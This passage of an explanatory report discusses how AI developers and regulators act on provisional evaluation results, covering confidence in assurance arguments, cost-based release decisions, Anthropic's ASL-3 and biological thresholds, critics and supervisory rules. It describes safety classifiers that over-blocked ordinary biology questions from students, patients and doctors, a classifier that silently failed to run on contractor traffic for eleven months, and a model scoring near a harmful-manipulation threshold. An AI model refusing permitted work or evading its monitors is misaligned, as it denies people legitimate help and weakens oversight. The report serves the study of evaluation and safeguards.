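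Safety engineers have tried to calculate such effects for decades. Companies in industries such as rail and oil often have to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve proposals for turning the strength of such an argument into a number. They tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer, and found one for nine of the twelve. Only two proposals came with any empirical assessment, and most relied on an example in which the result looked reasonable.

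One of the twelve uses weighted averages. In its example, confidence that a computation is correct is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a mathematical proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof and a completely wrong specification would produce a middling score, although proving that software meets the wrong specification doesn't show whether it is safe. Taking the minimum of the two would correctly give a low score in this case.

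Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but doesn't show that it does worse on average than unaided judgement. Settling that question would take controlled experiments or historical studies, and Graydon and Holloway argued that the burden of proof lay with the techniques' supporters.

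Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited role for numbers. Reviewers should first check that the argument is logically sound and try to refute it, and only then estimate how much doubt remains. These estimates can help them compare arguments or see where more evidence would be most useful. They point out that words can mislead too, as when officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted "fair chance" differently. They also acknowledge that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

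They have given up their own earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts:

confidence ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

doubt ≤ (1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)

If 20 claims each have 95% confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 36%, and adding up the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby found that such calculations always left very low confidence in the final conclusion, which is the numerical version of overflagging. Their new method combines claims according to how they relate. If two claims cover different circumstances, both have to hold, but if they address the same concern in different ways, the second can increase confidence. They report that this method avoids the counterexamples in the 2016 review, which removes one objection, but the experiments or historical studies that the review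 asked for are still missing.

Their method separates a measurement from the claim it is supposed to prove, and multiplies the strength of the link between them by confidence in any condition that link depends on. In the running example, the rough calculation for English, based on 32 flags in 400 answers, gave a 62% chance that the true harm rate was within the limit. For Korea, the condition is that the grader's error rates are the same in Korean. If an expert is 90% confident in that condition, the result is 56%; at 50% confidence, it is 31%. Both numbers are hard to defend because nobody has tested the grader in Korean, so the result depends mainly on the expert's guess. "Grader untested in Korean" describes the evidence better than either percentage, and it shows the developer what to test.

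The weakest-link rule needs testing too. The Korean release is a worked example with a plausible result, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway considered insufficient. A developer could take past releases whose results people later checked and see whether decisions with low status went wrong more often than the rest.

### Numbers with no lineage

The four-level scheme can enforce the proposal from Xia and colleagues that a signal without provenance or scope should not control an action. A number at level 0 because its record is missing may help people rank cases or decide what to investigate, but it must not open or close a gate. Without that record, nobody can check whether the number suits the decision, or find the decision again if the number proves wrong. An expired number with a complete record is less of a problem, because someone can repeat the original check.

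The proposal is a design recommendation, not an experimental finding. The survey also lists two unsolved questions about combining signals: when the result still agrees with outcomes, and when it remains valid for its stated subject and use. A status rule that carries every restriction forward can protect the scope, but it cannot make the combined number accurate.

Enforcing the proposal on borrowed scores would exclude a lot of data. For example, a gate that required the name of the platform that ran the model would reject nearly every row in the Every Eval Ever database. A developer's own tests are easier to cover, because the software that runs them can record the lineage automatically.

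## What a decision should do with a provisional input

In the running example, the gate returns "pass, provisional", and the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Under the rule from Srivastava and Sah, the developer may act only if its confidence exceeds a threshold set in advance. Otherwise, they suggest collecting more evidence, deferring the decision, adding compensating controls, or accepting that nobody can justify the decision yet. Which of these makes sense depends largely on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

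### The cost of passing and the cost of blocking

Suppose releasing a model with a harm rate above the 5% limit causes a loss of 5 units, and blocking a model within the limit causes a loss of 1 unit in forgone benefits. The English-language figures implied a roughly 38% chance that the true rate exceeded the limit. Besides releasing or blocking the model, the developer could measure again, at a loss of 0.2 units, and then make the right decision nine times in ten. Or it could release the model behind a filter that stops four-fifths of the harm and a fifth of the benefit.

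| Action | Cost if the rate is above the limit (38%) | Cost if it is within the limit (62%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Release with a filter | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Measure again, then decide | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

Releasing the model as it stands is the worst choice, even though the model is more likely than not to be within the limit. Releasing would be better than blocking only if the loss from a wrongful release were less than 1.6 times the loss from a wrongful block. The ranking of the other options is less stable. If measuring again carried a loss of 0.3 units instead of 0.2, the filter would have the lowest expected loss.

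The Korean release has no equivalent of the 38% figure, because nobody has tested the grader in Korean. The developer can still calculate how low the chance of exceeding the limit must be to justify release. If wrongly releasing is five times as bad as wrongly blocking, that chance must be below one in six, and somebody would have to defend the claim that it is. The five-to-one ratio is also a choice, and the record should name the person who made it.

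### Six possible responses

A margin is suitable when someone can estimate a number's error. The gate would compare the limit with the upper end of the interval, 10%, rather than with the corrected 4%. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a scheme for deciding whether a company should deploy an AI tool, bases every decision on the unfavourable end of the interval. Using a margin also fails some good models, especially when the test is small. It gives little protection against errors left out of the interval, and its size may be a guess. Anthropic's safety policy once required a sixfold buffer between its models and a danger threshold. The company dropped that figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

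Measuring again is worthwhile when the result is close to the limit and the new measurement has different errors from the old one. It takes time and labels, and rerunning the same grader would only repeat its mistakes. A developer could also exploit repeated measurement by stopping at the first pass. A model with a true harm rate of 8% passes the corrected gate about 19% of the time, but with three independent attempts it has a 47% chance of passing at least once. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many measurements to make and how to combine them.

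Some cases need a person because the missing evidence is about context, such as whether a customer's suspicious traffic is authorised security work. Review is slow and expensive, and its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Ali and colleagues estimate the errors left after review as

remaining error rate ≈ error rate × (1 − catch rate)

In a trial by Ali and colleagues at a global bank, 1.6% of the sentences in one model's credit memos were unsupported by the permitted sources. A reviewer who caught 70% of these would leave about 0.5% of sentences unsupported, and one who caught 40% would leave about 1%. The trial did not measure the catch rate, but Ali and colleagues suspect it is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as the drafts improve. They propose measuring it by planting known errors in the reviewers' work. At Michigan's unemployment agency, 44% of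 fraud findings were wrong even when an employee had played some part.

A time-limited approval suits cases where better evidence is due by a known date. For example, the developer might release the model for 60 days while people label Korean answers. Someone then has to prepare a second decision, and the time limit fails if the deadline passes and the model stays on sale. The approval should therefore expire automatically unless someone renews it.

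Choosing the reversible option makes sense when a mistake would show up quickly. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Withdrawal also cannot undo serious harm that has already happened. A small release does not automatically reduce the expected loss. With the figures above, offering the model to a tenth of users has an expected loss of 0.75 units, which is worse than blocking it unless the developer learns something from the trial. If nobody monitors the trial, it only delays part of the harm.

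Finally, the developer can act as if the model had crossed the threshold. This works best when missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm and the safeguards leave most uses of the model intact, like the filter in the table. The developer may apply safeguards that weren't needed. The approach fails if the safeguards don't work, or if people later treat the assumption as a finding. Anthropic has taken this approach to biological and chemical weapons risks since 2025.

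### Anthropic's precaution for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was its baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and theft. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the higher level if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined whether the model needed it. It later explained on its Frontier Red Team page that improving test results meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

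The rule put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe, as does the statistical test from Feng and colleagues, which certifies a model only on strong evidence. Unlike that test, the rule did not set a number for "sufficiently far".

The precaution had limited drawbacks because the safeguards were narrow. Classifiers monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a limited class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, which makes the weights harder to steal because they are a very large file. Anthropic reported a moderate increase in computing costs and warned that the classifiers might occasionally block legitimate requests.

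Preparation also mattered, because without it Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and releasing it with weaker protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting the standard in place even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it.

The decision was provisional, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was using Opus 4 as a reference point for other models. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) describes the rule in that month's risk report, under which models with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards, mainly on the basis of automated tests. Anthropic reserved its more expensive trials with people for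 weaker models near the boundary.

Anthropic said in the same passage that it was significantly uncertain how much real risk Opus 4 and later models posed. Attackers differ in skill and resources, and experts disagree about how much practical know-how the work requires. Evaluators also have to use substitute tasks because they cannot test the dangerous ones.

Under the weakest-link rule, every later classification based on this comparison inherits the uncertainty about Opus 4. For most models, the inherited error leads to too much protection. But a comparison of general capability could miss a model that is weaker overall but unusually good at biology.

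### The same practice in 2026

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

Anthropic's wording of these verdicts has varied between system cards. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that the model did not cross CB-2. It called the second verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It likewise treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities and, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2.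 The summary of that system card does not explain the change from "treat as having" to "has", which could reflect new evidence or just different phrasing. Recording the finding and the response in separate fields would remove the ambiguity.

Although the CB-2 verdict was negative, Anthropic launched Fable 5, the version of the model for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the software sent it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still got an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as a trade-off, because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

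This burdened students, patients and doctors with ordinary questions. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests, so a better classifier could avoid most of the earlier ones. Anthropic reported checking that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't say how often the classifier misses them, so the effect on safety can't be compared with the 85% drop. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists cannot yet use the model for research.

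Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards. For cybersecurity, where the new model was more capable, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it worked on its classifiers.

Uncertain test results did not automatically lead to precaution. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. These are good reasons to doubt the score, but Anthropic treated similar doubts about the biological tests as grounds for protection. A general rule would need to specify which safeguards an inconclusive result requires.

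OpenAI had a similar doubt about its upcoming model, Astra. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay protects against dangers that a classifier might miss, but it makes everyone wait, regardless of how they plan to use the model.

### What critics object to

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds such as CB-2 favour the answer "not crossed". To show that a model has crossed one, a company needs evidence about a whole process that it cannot ethically test, whereas it can show the opposite by pointing to a single missing or uncertain step. When the answer is "not crossed", Anthropic adds safeguards at its own discretion.

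The post proposes warning levels between the thresholds, tied to results that a company can collect, such as how long people take to complete part of the process with the model's help. The company would commit in advance to particular safeguards at each level, so partial evidence would become a reason to act. However, the post does not define the levels, and each would be another provisional threshold that needs its own evidence.

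Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count, because that is the purpose of a commitment and people rushing to release a model will tend to rationalise exceptions.

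The label "as if" has also caused confusion about which promises apply. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a 2025 forum post, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and wondered whether the distinction meant the company had not technically broken an earlier commitment. Companies could prevent this confusion by stating whether each duty applies only when a model is found to have reached a level, or also when it is treated as if it had.

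*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. It notes that the verdict relied heavily on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which could have made the model look weaker than it was. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess these risks before release, although it had done so for automated research.

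A precaution can be justified even when the evidence of danger is weak. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. It still concludes that activating ASL-3 was largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not rule it out. The cost table similarly shows that a filter can be worth having at a 38% chance of danger.

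### What laws and supervisors require

US bank supervisors addressed provisional models in SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. SR 11-7 said that reports used for decisions should be clear to people who don't build models, and that ranges of estimates can show decision-makers how robust a result is. Banks could adjust uncertain results conservatively or give them less weight. The guidance also warned that an extreme value from an estimated distribution is not conservative if the distribution is wrong. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that Crater's predictions would stay conservative for a much larger piece of foam.

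The Bank of England's SS1/23, which took effect in 2024, covers banks that use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The Bank expects them to adjust for a model's known weaknesses, restrict how staff use it, and treat any use outside its intended purpose as a temporary exception that needs approval. This comes close to combining a margin with time-limited approval.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could affect accuracy. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limitations and be aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, deferred them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as Ali and colleagues note. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus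 on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the later of the two new dates.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's code of practice addresses uncertainty more directly. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as a test that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that might fail. The company's report to the EU's AI Office must explain the margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

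Ho and colleagues report that US government agencies with high-impact AI must test it before use in conditions that reflect the real world, assess its impact and then monitor it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy receive each risk report, along with the internal criticism of it, before they approve the report.

| Rule | Who must receive the limits of a number |
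|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Decision-makers, in the reports they use |
| SS1/23 | Those who approve exceptions, and senior management |
| EU AI Act | The organisation that uses the system, through its instructions |
| EU code of practice | The company's decision-makers, who must apply a margin, and the AI Office |
| US federal AI rules | An independent reviewer within the agency |
| Anthropic's policy | The two executives who approve the risk report |

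All of these rules require more than filing a document, but they differ in how close the information gets to an individual decision. Instructions can go unread while staff act on thousands of outputs. The code of practice is stronger because it requires the uncertainty to change the comparison. None of the rules requires a score to carry a machine-readable status, so a company could comply with them and still have a gate that reads only the 4%.

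### How people react to stated uncertainty

Officials and companies sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this concern with 5,780 participants in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Telling people in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

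This supports printing "4%, interval 0% to 10%" in a release report. It does not show that an executive would decide better after reading it, because the participants judged news about topics such as unemployment and did not make approval decisions.

Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a decision in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers. They still relied on it too much in some cases. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Small changes in wording can matter, so a developer should test the wording of a flag on the people who will read it.

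Hedging helps only if it appears in the right places. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues found that people who read language models' standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence. Such wording would still not show whether anyone had checked the answers.

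Warnings that appear too often lose their effect. In a 2006 review of drug safety alerts in hospital prescribing systems, van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many overrides were reasonable, because the alert did not matter for that patient. But doctors who dismiss irrelevant alerts all day may also dismiss an important one. Nearly every result in the public audit of AI evaluations lacked a setting, so if each one carried a warning, people would soon stop noticing them. This is another reason to show only the flags that could change the decision.

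### Rules for a gate with no reader

A fully automated gate doesn't lose trust or get tired of warnings. It also can't be cautious on its own initiative, so a flag has no effect unless somebody has written a rule for it. The right rule depends on the decision, as this possible set for a release gate and an account ban illustrates:

| What the gate reads | Model release | Account ban |
|---|---|---|
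| Validated, clearly on one side of the limit | Release or block | Ban or take no action |
| Validated, but the interval crosses the limit | Hold and order more labels | Restrict risky functions and ask a reviewer |
| Not validated for this use | Hold, or release with safeguards if someone approves | Ask a reviewer before any ban |
| Status missing or unreadable | Hold and alert the record's owner | Leave the account alone and alert the record's owner |

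Holding a release keeps things as they are and usually prevents harm. Keeping things as they are with an account leaves a possible attacker active, while a ban could cut off an innocent customer. A single default such as "if in doubt, block" would therefore be cautious for releases but reckless for accounts.

A flag can also trigger the wrong rule. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons failed to run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, and Mowshowitz reports that the cause was an "internal use" flag on that traffic. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. The software presumably skipped the check because of the flag, as designed, although the traffic came from outside contractors. A developer can look for such faults with the method that Ali and colleagues propose for human reviewers. The developer would send records with known defects,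 such as an expired grader or a missing status, through the gate and count how many it stops.

### Fixing limits before the results arrive

People who want a release could abuse any of these responses if they were allowed to choose among them after seeing the score. To prevent this, EnterpriseVal has the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on the rules in a signed charter before anyone sees the results. They must record any later change as a deviation.

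Each measure gets two limits. The outer limit is the minimum acceptable level given the harm of failure and the controls already in place. The inner limit is the level at which the tool can expand without extra controls. The gate then works as follows:

- **Reject** if the unfavourable end of any interval misses its outer limit.
- **Conditional** if every interval meets its outer limit but at least one misses its inner limit. The tool may run with extra review or a narrower scope, and with a date for reaching the inner limit.
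- **Scale** if every interval meets its inner limit.

Suppose the release gate had an outer limit of 5% and an inner limit of 3%. The gate's interval of 0% to 10% contains both limits. Ali and colleagues write that such a result should lead to more samples instead of a verdict, but their algorithm returns "reject" and adds a flag for too little data. For a release, this has a similar effect to asking for more samples, as long as someone reads the flag and orders more labels.

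The amount of evidence depends on what the system does and what is at stake. With autonomy a scored from 0 to 4 and consequences c from 1 to 4, the required level of evaluation is

E = (a + c) / 2, rounded up

A tool that drafts credit memos for a person to edit has little autonomy (1) but serious consequences (3), so it needs level 2, which includes confidence intervals and repeated runs. Level 4 adds attacks by testers, independent validation and monitoring during use. The formula is another chosen parameter, and under it, low autonomy can offset serious consequences. A system with no autonomy and the most serious consequences would also need only level 2.

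The bank trial showed why it helps to write the rules first. The charters exposed two limits in the wrong order and a design in which the model would have graded its own errors. They also mattered for choosing between two models that drafted credit memos. With equal weights on every measure, Llama 4 scored 2.59 and Gemini 2.5 scored 2.45. With more weight on accurate sourcing, Gemini led by 2.62 to 2.37, so anyone free to choose the weights afterwards could have picked the winner.

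A limit also means little without an interval. Gemini found 80% of the policy problems it should have flagged, so it just missed the inner limit of "more than 80%". The trial did not record sample sizes or intervals, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that its verdicts only illustrate the rule. They also expect strict gates to lead to fewer approvals that are later reversed, but nobody has tested this. Strict gates can also reject good tools. A tool with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent measures has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

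Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. In 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed often. Fixing tests in advance is difficult for frontier developers, because a test may be obsolete by the time a board approves it. It is much less of a problem for a bank that checks credit memos. Even a company that cannot name its tests a year ahead could set the limit and the response for each test before running it, which would answer part of the critics' complaint about discretion.

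An approved decision also needs triggers for review. In EnterpriseVal, any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the people who review its work requires a new evaluation. Software can detect most of these changes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the risk is significantly higher. Anthropic's triggers avoid a new analysis for every small update, but they depend on its own judgement of what is significant, which may rest on the same provisional tests.
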